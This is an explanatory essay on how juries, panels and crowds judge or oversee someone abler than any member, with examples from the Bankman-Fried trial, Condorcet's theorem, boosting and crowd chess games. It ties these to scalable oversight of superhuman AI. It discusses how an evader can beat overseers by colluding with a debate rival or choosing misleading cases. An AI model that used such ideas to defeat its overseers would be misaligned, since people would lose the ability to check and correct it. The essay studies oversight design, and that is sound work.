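# How groups oversee individuals smarter than any of their members, and whether this can work for superhuman AI

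## What does it mean for a group to oversee someone smarter than all its members?

Groups often have to judge, check or restrain someone more able than any of their members. Juries, legislatures and company boards do this, as do scientists reading a gifted colleague's paper. In October 2023, twelve New Yorkers served on the jury in the Manhattan federal trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of FTX, which had once been the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried Now Has a Jury* (2023) lists a physician's assistant, a librarian and a nurse among the jurors. MalaysiaNow's *Sam Bankman-Fried's jury selected, opening statements expected* (2023) also mentions a retired investment banker, so the panel had some financial knowledge. Still, probably none of the jurors could have built the exchange or devised the scheme. After a month-long trial, they took less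 than five hours to find Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The puzzle is how people can competently judge something that none of them could have produced. Merrick Garland, then US attorney general, touched on this after a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried. In the Justice Department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Statement on Guilty Verdict in Jury Trial* (2023), he warned people who hide crimes behind something they claim "no one else is smart enough to understand". The jurors had to decide whether Bankman-Fried had told customers their money was safe while spending it, which did not require them to understand much of his business. To explain how it worked, prosecutors called three former members of his inner circle, all of whom had pleaded guilty.

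An appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026 and called the evidence robust, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). But the jury heard the case only after the damage was done. The hole in FTX's accounts came to light when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, and by then they had lost about $8 billion. A single conviction is also weak evidence about juries in general, since gifted fraudsters who escape detection never face one.

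An overseer is a person, group or system that judges another's conduct or claims and can act on the judgment. The capability gap is how much better the overseen party is than the overseer at the task in question. That last phrase matters. Bankman-Fried presumably knew far more than the jurors about running an exchange, but that is no reason to think the defendant was better at lying than they were at noticing lies. (The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, later described the testimony as evasive and repeatedly perjured.)

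An overseer may also have a structural advantage, meaning a power or rule that favours it regardless of its skill. Examples include a veto and a subpoena, which orders someone to testify or hand over documents. Two months before the trial, Judge Kaplan jailed Bankman-Fried for probable witness tampering, which required legal authority but no knowledge of cryptocurrency. The burden of proof is also a structural advantage for the overseer when it rests on the overseen party, as when a company must convince a regulator that a new drug is safe. In a criminal trial, it rests on the prosecution, so it helps the defendant.

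### Three jobs under one name

"Oversight" covers three jobs, and a group may do one of them well and another badly.

People usually think of oversight as judging whether a claim is true. Someone asserts that the customers' funds are safe, or that a theorem holds, so the overseer at least has a definite statement to accept or reject.

Detecting misconduct is different because the person at fault will not point out what needs examining. The overseer has to notice that something is wrong, possibly among thousands of innocent transactions. Access to records and to insiders willing to talk can matter more here than cleverness. At FTX, misconduct went undetected for years while Bankman-Fried falsified business records and publicly reassured customers, investors and regulators.

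A group also oversees someone by being able to stop or remove them, which depends more on power than on insight. A board can dismiss a chief executive whose strategy it does not understand. This power partly makes up for poor judgment, because overseers who cannot tell whether a plan is good can still refuse it. But they will also refuse good plans, and the more capable the person, the more those plans would have been worth. Power is also of little use without detection, because a court can imprison a fraudster only after somebody has found the fraud.

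### Checking an answer and producing one

Much of the hope for weak overseers rests on verification, which means checking that a claim or result is right. Verifying a result can take far less skill than producing it. Sudoku is a standard example, used in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A solver may have to try and abandon many candidates, but a checker only has to confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. A patient child could do each of these checks, and they are the same whether a beginner or a genius filled in the grid.

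Factoring shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. To find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, you can try dividing it by each prime in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which first works on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the same task with two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can confirm the right pair in a split second, but finding the pair from the product is practically impossible. On this one question, a checker who can only multiply could catch a wrong answer from someone of any ability.

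Sudoku and factoring don't show that checking is easier than solving in general, because both have an exact standard of correctness, settled in advance, and the answer itself gives the checker everything they need. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly in this way, roughly speaking, NP. Most of them believe that some NP problems are far harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it. But NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so intuitions drawn from it may not hold for other problems.

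Claims that something is absent can be harder to confirm than to refute. If a programmer says that a piece of software has no security holes, confirming this may mean ruling out every possible attack, which can be harder than writing the software, while a single working attack is enough to refute it. So an overseer who can't confirm the claim may still judge it well if someone else has a reason to look for a hole.

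Long-range strategy is even harder to oversee. Suppose a general proposes giving up a province now to win the war in three years. The war council has no list of 27 things to check. To assess the plan, it has to predict how the enemy will respond and whether the allies will stay loyal, which is most of the work of making the plan. If the general sees further than the council does, the council's best objections may be ones the general has already answered. The council could wait for the result, but by then the province would be lost, and a single result can't show whether the general was skilled or lucky. A reader's comment under AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes the extreme version in chess, where a strong human player who sees a modern program make a move that looks wrong should conclude that the move is probably good.

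The same condition matters for scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, writes in its teaching material that these methods can work only if verifying an output is easier than generating it.

### Three methods

Pooling means combining many separate judgments into one, by vote, average or discussion. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* calls the combining rule an aggregation procedure and argues that a group's success can depend on which one it uses. Pooling can help because people err in different directions. If one person guesses too high and another too low, the average is nearer the truth than at least one of them, and with many people much of the random error cancels. Correlated errors, the mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases, do not cancel. Twelve jurors fooled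 by the same charming witness are not much better than one. A panel's effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges who would provide the same information as the panel. For a panel of twelve whose members always agree, that number is one.

In an adversarial process, parties with opposed interests attack each other's claims before a judge. A rival finds the flaw in a clever argument, and the judge only has to recognise it once it has been pointed out. This requires a rival who is about as capable as the party under attack and really wants to win. If the two collude, the judge is worse off than with no rival at all. Goldman (2010), in *Systems-oriented social epistemology*, proposes comparing institutions by how well they promote truth and avoid error, and contrasts adversarial courts with inquisitorial ones, where the judge leads the investigation. AI researchers have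 adapted the adversarial idea as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who decides between them.

Division of labour in checking means splitting a claim or task into parts that different overseers can each check. If 27 people each check one row, column or box of the sudoku grid, and one more compares the grid with the printed clues, the group can certify the whole solution although none of the 27 has seen more than nine squares. Scientists divide their work more loosely, by specialty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* credits the philosopher Philip Kitcher with drawing attention to how science organises this labour and to the value of diversity among researchers. Dividing the checking works only if the claim can be split so that the whole is right whenever every part is right. The general's plan is hard to split this way, because every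 regiment's orders may be sensible and the campaign may still be a disaster.

Most working institutions mix the three. In a jury trial, two opposing sides argue, expert witnesses address the questions that require expertise, and twelve jurors pool their opinions.

### Putting a number on the gap

Whether any of this works presumably depends on how far ahead the overseen party is, so it helps to have a unit. Chess supplies one in the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which only the difference between two players matters. If the opponent leads by *d* points, a player's expected score is

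expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, so an expected score of 36% means 36 points from 100 games, not necessarily 36 wins. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a table that differs slightly from the formula (FIDE, 2023).

| Opponent's lead | Calculation | Expected score | FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 / (1 + 10^0.25) | 36% | 36% |
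| 400 points | 1 / (1 + 10) | 9.1% | 8% |
| 800 points | 1 / (1 + 100) | 1.0% | 0% |

Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. Real games follow the curve fairly well, though weaker players do slightly better than it predicts. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) examined 1.54 million rated games from 2007 to 2010. Players with a lead of exactly 400 points scored 88.2%, and those with leads of 700 to 900 points typically scored between 98% and 100%.

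Magnus Carlsen led FIDE's December 2026 list with a rating of 2804, and the next two players were 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Either of them would expect to score about 48% against Carlsen. The lowest rating FIDE publishes is 1400, and by the rating formula a player with that rating would score about three points in 10,000 games against him.

Chess programs are rated against a separate pool of opponents. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports 4093 points for the program Stockfish 18 on one list and 3829 on another, where the games begin from different starting positions. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from either number would not give a meaningful gap.

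Unlike chess players, an overseer and the party it oversees seldom play by the same rules. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the chess rating formula by giving each AI model one rating as an overseer and another as the party trying to get past an overseer. It also separates general ability from skill at the particular contest. In its model, skill is flat at first (a toddler loses every game of chess), then rises with general ability, then levels off once a player has nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe.

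The upper plateau is the interesting part for a weak overseer. In one of the test games, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who starts with 1 and answers every addition of *k* with 5 − *k* will land on 6, 11, 16 and 21. A schoolchild who moves first and knows this strategy will beat any opponent, however intelligent. The structural advantage of moving first, together with a little knowledge, makes the capability gap irrelevant in this game.

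Between the plateaus, the gap still matters, though less than it may appear to. In an invented example, the overseen party leads by 800 points in general ability, but for both sides only half of any difference in that ability carries over into the contest. This cuts the effective lead to 400 points and raises the overseer's expected score from 1% to 9%. If the rules are worth another 300 points to the overseer, the lead shrinks to 100 and the expected score rises to 36%. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight along these lines, with rules that favour the overseer and tasks in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the evader. Outside games, such figures are only a loose guide, because financiers and generals have no Elo ratings.

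The central question is still whether pooling, adversarial process and division of labour work at any gap in ability, or only because human abilities lie close together. The chess ratings show that people can be far apart in a single skill, so "close together" here means roughly that Carlsen can usually explain a move in a way a club player can follow, and that there are always a few people nearly as good as Carlsen who can tell whether the explanation is honest. Bankman-Fried's former colleagues gave the jury in Manhattan this kind of help.

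If the methods work by breaking a problem into checks that the overseer can already do perfectly, like the 27 checks on a sudoku, they should work just as well against a smarter opponent. But if they depend on testimony from the opponent's near-equals, they should fail when it has none, or when its only near-equals are on its side. AI Impacts asked a version of this question about controlling powerful human organisations. It asked whether control requires limiting how intelligent the organisation becomes, or whether some mechanisms remain as effective as its intelligence grows. Researchers disagree about whether human experience can answer this for AI systems far smarter than any human.

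## When does a group judge better than its best member?

A group can easily judge better than its average member. In a 1924 experiment that AI Impacts describes, people estimated an object's weight, and the average of their guesses was more accurate than individual guesses, especially in larger groups. But a group checking someone abler than all its members needs to judge better than its best member too. Otherwise, that member could do the checking just as well alone, provided the others know who it is, which they often don't.

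### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest mathematical case for group judgment in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Condorcet's theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, is that a larger group is then more likely to be right (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

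Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any member. For *n* voters who are each right with probability *p*, the same reasoning gives

probability of a correct majority = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

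where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. With 101 voters at 60%, about 61 correct votes are expected, give or take 5, so a count of 50 or fewer is rare.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows that when most members lean the wrong way, a bigger group is more reliably wrong, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the members have.

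The theorem also assumes equally good voters, so it doesn't cover a group with one outstanding member. If one of three voters is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The group would do better to let the expert decide. If members were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would need more than thirty of them to match the expert.

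The more serious problem for an overseer is that nobody is equally good on every case. People are probably wrong more often than right on some types of case, and the encyclopedia gives the example of cases with "seemingly honest but lying witnesses". Suppose each member is right 70% of the time on four cases in five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth, which is misleading. One member is then right 64% of the time overall. A panel of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time. This is an improvement as long as the cases arrive by chance.

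But a clever fraudster can influence which cases the panel sees. If the fraudster can make every case misleading, a single member is right 40% of the time and the panel 2%. The overseers would then do better to let one randomly chosen member decide than to hold a vote. They could also reverse the majority's verdict, but only if they knew that the cases were misleading.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still judge better than small ones. Theorems of this kind can rest on a weaker premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a tendency to competence. It means roughly that members' accuracy is a given amount above chance at least as often as it is the same amount below. This seems plausible when nobody has selected the cases, but an opponent who selects them has a strong incentive to choose cases that make it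 false.

### How many votes a panel is really worth

Even honest cases produce correlated errors. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they have still heard the same witnesses and learned the same methods, and perhaps sat in the same hot room. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two members, a panel of *n* has

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

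The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance as the average of *n* correlated votes. If a single vote has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. If each pair of votes has correlation *r*, the average of *n* votes has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives this number.

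At *r* = 0.1, ten members are worth 5.3 votes, 101 members are worth 9.2, and a thousand are worth 9.9. No panel is worth more than ten, however large it is. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* gives 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), which approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows, which is ten here. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), the operations researchers Clemen and Winkler described this kind of limit, showing that a set of dependent sources is worth only some smaller number of independent ones.

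Even a correlation of 0.1 between voters makes a large group much less accurate. When 101 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about nine independent voters, whose majority is right 73% of the time. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) calls a correlation of 0.1 relatively low, and the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent votes.

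That 73% is a rough figure, because the formula measures how tightly the share of correct votes clusters, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if shared influences never push members' chances of being right below one half, a large enough panel still converges on the truth, only more slowly. In situations where those influences do push them below one half, adding voters doesn't make the majority right. So for an overseer, the average correlation matters less than whether an opponent can find a situation that fools most of the panel.

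*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the ceiling for judges who are all correlated to the same degree, and warns against applying it to panels with a different structure. For example, if nine members share a teacher and the tenth does not, giving the tenth extra weight may produce better judgments than an equal vote would.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Since more members of the same kind add little, an obvious remedy is to look for members of different kinds. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of able problem solvers can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to resemble each other.

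Their main evidence was a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). It uses a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, where greater height represents a better answer. A searcher has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It tries each in turn, moves whenever the step lands on a higher point, and stops when none of the three helps. The next member of the team then continues from there, and the team keeps taking turns until no member can find a higher point. There are 1,320 possible searchers. Over 1,000 random rings, teams of the nine best searchers reached an average height of 92.53, and teams of nine random searchers reached 94.82. The random team won 97.6% of the time, though by only about 2%. On one ring, all nine of the best searchers used the steps 4 and 12, so most of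 them could add little once the first had finished.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, now known as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the idea with four answers, *a* to *d*, ordered from worst to best. One solver can improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Another can only improve *b* to *c*. The first is better on average, but a hundred copies of it starting from *a* would all stop at *b*, while the two solvers together would reach *d*. The theorem assumes that no solver reaches the best answer from every starting point, that no solver ever makes an answer worse, and that some solver in the pool can always improve an answer that isn't yet the best. It concludes that a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers.

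In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. In her example, there are six distinct solvers. If you pick fifty at random, with repeats, you almost certainly get at least one of each, and the theorem assumes that such a group always finds the best solution. If you instead draw 10,000 and keep the best fifty, you almost certainly get fifty copies of the best solver, which do no better than one. The random group therefore wins, but real employers don't choose between random hires and identical copies of one person. Thompson also found that the theorem's assumptions generally fail in Hong and Page's simulation, so the theorem doesn't support the simulation's results. And when she assembled teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than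 the median random team, which suggested to her that the benefit came from randomness.

Defenders have a good answer to the last point. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it rates (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead chose teams non-randomly to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat the random ones. So variety does explain the result, if variety means having more step lengths to try. They also note that in 2007 Page had already supplied a condition that repairs a technical gap Thompson found in the theorem.

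Thompson's broader complaint has held up better. On a purely random ring, the best searchers are mostly lucky, since doing well on one ring hardly predicts doing well on the next. Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights and skill carried over from one ring to another. Beyond a modest degree of smoothness, the teams of top performers won, though barely (in one setting, 0.760 against 0.756 on a scale up to 1). Allowing a wider range of step lengths put the random teams ahead again. Romaniega replaced the assumption of clones, and some others, with assumptions he considers more realistic and derived an opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes, after another replication, that diversity may sometimes win but that we can't reliably learn when from these models.

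The model assumes that everyone agrees which of two points is higher, so a team member who can't find a better answer can still recognise one when shown it. Both sides mention this assumption but seldom dispute it, although it matters more for oversight than what they do dispute. If a clever opponent could make a low point look high, the whole team would move towards it, whatever its mix of step lengths.

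Diversity is more directly useful against an opponent. Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), model two defenders of an organisation that an attacker can approach in twenty ways. Each defender can guard ten of these, with a 70% chance of stopping an attack on any one. If both guard the same ten, they stop 91% of attacks there and none elsewhere, which averages about 46% if the attacker chooses at random. If they split the twenty between them, they stop 70% of attacks everywhere. An attacker who knows which ten are unguarded would get past the overlapping pair every time.

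### Boosting: many weak judges into one strong one

A result from computer science seems stronger than either of these. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), Robert Schapire proved that a method that produces judges only slightly better than a coin toss can be turned into one that is almost always right. The proof requires that the original method still produce a judge who beats chance by some fixed margin, no matter how much weight each case is given. The technique is now called boosting.

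Schapire's construction uses three judges at a time. The first learns from the original cases. The second learns from a reweighted set on which the first does no better than a coin toss, so it has to pick up something the first missed. The third learns only from cases on which the first two disagree, and the three decide by majority vote. If each judge is wrong at most a fraction *e* of the time on its own set, the majority is wrong at most 3*e*² − 2*e*³ of the time on the original cases. With *e* = 0.4, the bound is 35%. Three such trios can be combined in the same way, and the step can be repeated. The bound then falls to 28%, 20%, 10% and finally 3%, with 3⁵ = 243 judges.

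The expression 3*e*² − 2*e*³ is also exactly the error rate of a majority vote among three independent judges who each err with probability *e*. Boosting therefore gets the benefit of independence from judges who aren't naturally independent, by training each new one on what the others got wrong.

Suppose three judges face three cases, and each judge gets a different one wrong. Two judges are then right on every case, so the majority vote is always correct. However the cases are weighted, some judge also beats chance, because at least one is right on two thirds or more of the total weight. But suppose there is a fourth case that all three get wrong. If all the weight is on that case, no judge is right, and no way of combining their votes can help. More generally, if no weighted vote of the available judges gets every case right, there is some weighting of the cases on which no judge beats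 chance. Yoav Freund and Schapire later showed this by treating boosting as a game between someone who picks judges and someone who picks cases.

An overseen party that looks for weaknesses is in effect the second player. Boosting also needs training cases with known answers. A tax office can train auditors on last year's frauds, but a new kind of fraud devised by someone smarter than all the auditors may be the fourth case.

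### What happens when real groups try

Marjorie Shaw's *A Comparison of Individuals and Small Groups in the Rational Solution of Complex Problems* (1932) gave students puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-person boat without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. On the first three puzzles, 21 students working alone found 5 solutions in 63 attempts, or 8%. Five groups of four found 8 in 15 attempts, or 53%.

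Some of this advantage comes simply from group size, because a group of four has four chances of including someone who would have solved the puzzle alone. Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon made this point in 1955. If each person has an 8% chance, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%. Shaw's groups still beat this figure, which is the fair comparison with the best member. They did about as well as the best of nine people working separately. This calculation treats the puzzles as equally hard, and five groups are too few to measure the gain precisely. Part of the advantage seems to have come from catching errors. AI Impacts reports that on two later problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them.

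Patrick Laughlin and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 760 students, in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006). In these problems, ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a secret order. On each trial the solver proposes a sum in letters, gets the answer in letters, and then guesses at the code. Solvers can discover clever moves, such as asking for the sum of all ten letters. The ten digits add to 45, so the answer reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5.

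Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex sums. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals. Groups of five did no better than groups of three, so the benefit of adding members seems to have stopped at three. In an earlier experiment with games of twenty questions, groups also beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

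Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues varied the difficulty of a task in *Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (2021). Their 1,200 participants assigned imaginary students to rooms, trying to score as many points as possible without breaking rules about who could live near whom. Everyone first worked alone. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work alone again or in groups of three. On the complex versions, groups were about as fast as the fastest of three individuals and scored more points for the time they spent than the most efficient one. On the simple versions, the burden of coordinating outweighed the benefit. Even on the complex versions, though, the highest-scoring individuals still tended to produce better solutions than the groups, which beat everyone else.

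A better-known line of research is about why some groups do better than others. Anita Woolley and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores. This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) or the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19), and more strongly with how evenly people took turns to speak.

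Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found nearly the opposite in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking did not have the predicted effect. Their sample was less than half the size of Woolley's, so the question isn't settled, but their result makes it risky to count on good teamwork as a substitute for able members. Neither result shows whether groups typically beat their best member.

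### Whether people know the right answer when they see it

The clearest wins came on problems with what Laughlin called a demonstrable answer. Someone who has solved the letter code, for example, can prove it with arithmetic the others already understand. The person with the answer has to be willing and able to explain it, and the others have to know enough to recognise that it is right. Then only one member needs to find each step, and different members can find different steps, so the group can get further than any of them could alone.

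When nobody can demonstrate the answer, a group has to use something like a vote, and a correct minority may lose. *The more the merrier?*, a study of strategic problems, found that large groups might not be preferable when problems are complex and their solutions are hard to demonstrate. The type of task also affects whom to recruit. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research suggests that diversity matters more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems.

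Spotting a liar is closer to an overseer's job than either, and nobody can prove the answer on the spot. The evidence on this task is less encouraging. AI Impacts describes a 2015 study in which groups with a history of working together detected deception better than newly formed ones. The study cites earlier research that found no difference between new groups and individuals, and a jury is a new group.

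The measured gains over the best member are therefore small, and on many tasks there are none. In Shaw's result, the most favourable to groups, a group of four matched the best of nine ordinary students, who is still far below the level of an expert such as a chess grandmaster. Laughlin's groups gained nothing from a fourth or fifth member. No one in these experiments chose problems to exploit the group's blind spots or argued skilfully for a wrong answer, as an opponent would.

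## What happened when crowds and teams played stronger opponents at chess and Go?

Unlike the groups in Shaw's and Laughlin's experiments, crowds and teams playing chess or Go face an opponent. These games are among the cleanest ways to measure the effect of pooling, because the players' strength is roughly known, the stronger side is trying to win, and the result is clear. Since 1999, several star players have each played a single game against thousands of people, who voted on their side's moves.

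A chess crowd has to come up with good moves, while an overseer may only have to judge someone else's, which is often easier. But an overseer can also be deceived, whereas a chess champion can't hide a piece or lie about where it stands, because both sides see the whole board. So the games are decent evidence about how well groups pool their judgment against a stronger opponent, but poor evidence about whether they can detect deception.

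### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to vote on the opposing moves. About 50,000 people voted at least once, and around 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four official coaches, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move. Voters then had 18 hours to choose, and their side, called the World, played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

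Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about Kasparov's game against the World as a case of mass collaboration, reports that Kasparov put more energy into it than into any other game of his career and often couldn't tell who was winning. Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, had easily beaten an earlier crowd that voted on its moves.

Nielsen thinks coordination made the difference, and he gives much of the credit to one of the coaches, Irina Krush. Krush was 15 and was rated lower than two of the other coaches. But she read the game's public forum, which the other experts mostly ignored, and corresponded with stronger players. She also built a public analysis tree, which set out possible moves, the replies to them, and the best arguments and refutations anyone had found. This helped people avoid analyzing lines that somebody else had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the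 World always played the move Krush recommended.

A vote can only choose among moves that people have already thought of. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) traces the ideas for those moves to many people. Krush found the surprising tenth move on an old pocket chess set. The eighteenth came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won FIDE's world championship while the game was in progress. A forum member known as "Yasha" suggested the twenty-sixth, and Krush recommended it only after another grandmaster had spent a night working through the most worrying replies.

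This divides the work of checking, and it suits chess because much chess analysis is demonstrable in Laughlin's sense. Few voters could have found the reply that refutes a tempting move, but once someone has posted it, the rest can play it through and see that it works.

Most voters did none of this analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that there were 10 to 20 regular analysts and that 90–95% of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. In effect, the voters were choosing between experts much stronger than themselves. Some voted very badly, and on one move 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. This did little harm because, as a reader of Nielsen's essay points out, a typical position offers about thirty moves, so foolish votes scatter while sensible ones concentrate on two or three.

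### The disputed vote and the losing move

That protection fails if the bad votes are coordinated. At move 51, Krush and most of the forum's analysts wanted to move the king into the corner. A pawn move beat it by 38% to 34%, according to US Chess' *Kasparov vs. the World*, and a hacker boasted of having stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but two moves later a forum member, Martin Sims, single-handedly gave 5% of the vote to a move that threw away the queen. Krush had also posted her recommendation late at move 51, so it isn't clear whether fraud decided that vote.

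The World could still have drawn after that vote. At move 52, two coaches recommended a second-best king move, a third recommended the right one, and the fourth was away. The second-best move won narrowly. The losing mistake came at move 54, when the World followed Krush's recommendation to give up a pawn. Marko and Haworth conclude that a queen move would have held the draw, and analysis with modern chess programs supports this, according to The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024).

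The World's best analysts made the losing mistake, using the method that had worked well for fifty moves. They believed the sacrifice led to a draw, and it took a specially computed database of endgame positions to show that it didn't. The position was already lost four moves later, when an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site and infuriated the forum's members.

### Was Kasparov really playing a crowd?

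Kasparov said that his real opponent was SmartChess, the company that managed Krush. Krush and Regan deny this and write that, in some respects, "Irina Krush" was a pseudonym for the forum.

A strong player who commented on Nielsen's essay sided with Kasparov and gave the credit to Krush and Khalifman. He estimated that Kasparov was 300 to 400 rating points above Krush and about 150 above Khalifman. By the Elo formula, Krush would be expected to score 9% to 15% against Kasparov, and Khalifman about 30%. The commenter would also have bet on three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov if they analysed together at one move a day. Another commenter, who had voted in the game, recalled that by move 18 he had stopped reading the other coaches because he knew whose advice the World would follow.

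The objection seems right about the 50,000, most of whom added little beyond a vote for somebody else's idea, but it doesn't show that pooling failed. The main contributors were all weaker than Kasparov, yet together they would probably have drawn if they had played one more accurate queen move, even though Kasparov could read their public deliberations and had strong advisers and computers of his own. But the difference in strength they had to make up was between Kasparov and Khalifman. We can't tell from this game how the World would have done without anyone within a few hundred rating points of the champion.

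### Larger crowds

The website Chess.com later revived the format, with much larger crowds.

| Opponent | Crowd | Result for the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov, 1999 | about 50,000 | lost in 62 moves |
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | 68,969 | lost in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen, 2025 | about 143,000 | drew in 32 moves |
| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 | lost in 41 moves |
| Judit Polgar, 2026 | about 77,000 | lost in 27 moves |

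Green's *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* reports that Anand, a former world champion, had four coaches against him and set out to learn from Kasparov's experience. The Spectator's chess column praises his choice of a murky opening in which the World had plenty of chances to go wrong. At move 14 the World captured a pawn, a natural move that also defended one pawn and attacked another, but it allowed a crushing attack on the king. This was a chess example of the misleading cases in which a bigger group is more reliably wrong.

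The Carlsen game began on 4 April 2025 and lasted 46 days. The crowd had five coaches and 24 hours to choose each move, and the pieces started in a random arrangement, which made memorised openings useless. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that at move five, 35% of the crowd voted for a move that would have lost a piece, about 700 votes short of the sound move that was played. That margin was small, since the crowd cast roughly 16,000 votes a move, or 508,000 in all.

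After that the crowd focused on trading pieces and avoiding disasters. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, said the guiding question was "How will he win if we don't collapse?" Carlsen thought he was slightly better early on, then played imprecisely and never got another chance. The crowd forced a draw by repeating the position.

Six months later an even larger crowd lost to Levy Rozman, a popular chess teacher and international master, one rank below grandmaster. TarjeiJS's *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* reports Mattson's complaint that the forum could not talk the majority out of its "capturing fever". At move 17 voters made a pawn push that the coaches had warned against a move earlier. The crowd's best move of the game, which the coaches had campaigned for, won by 17 votes. In February 2026 Polgar, who had retired from competitive chess more than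 a decade earlier, beat another crowd, and had a decisive advantage by move 15, according to TarjeiJS's *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*.

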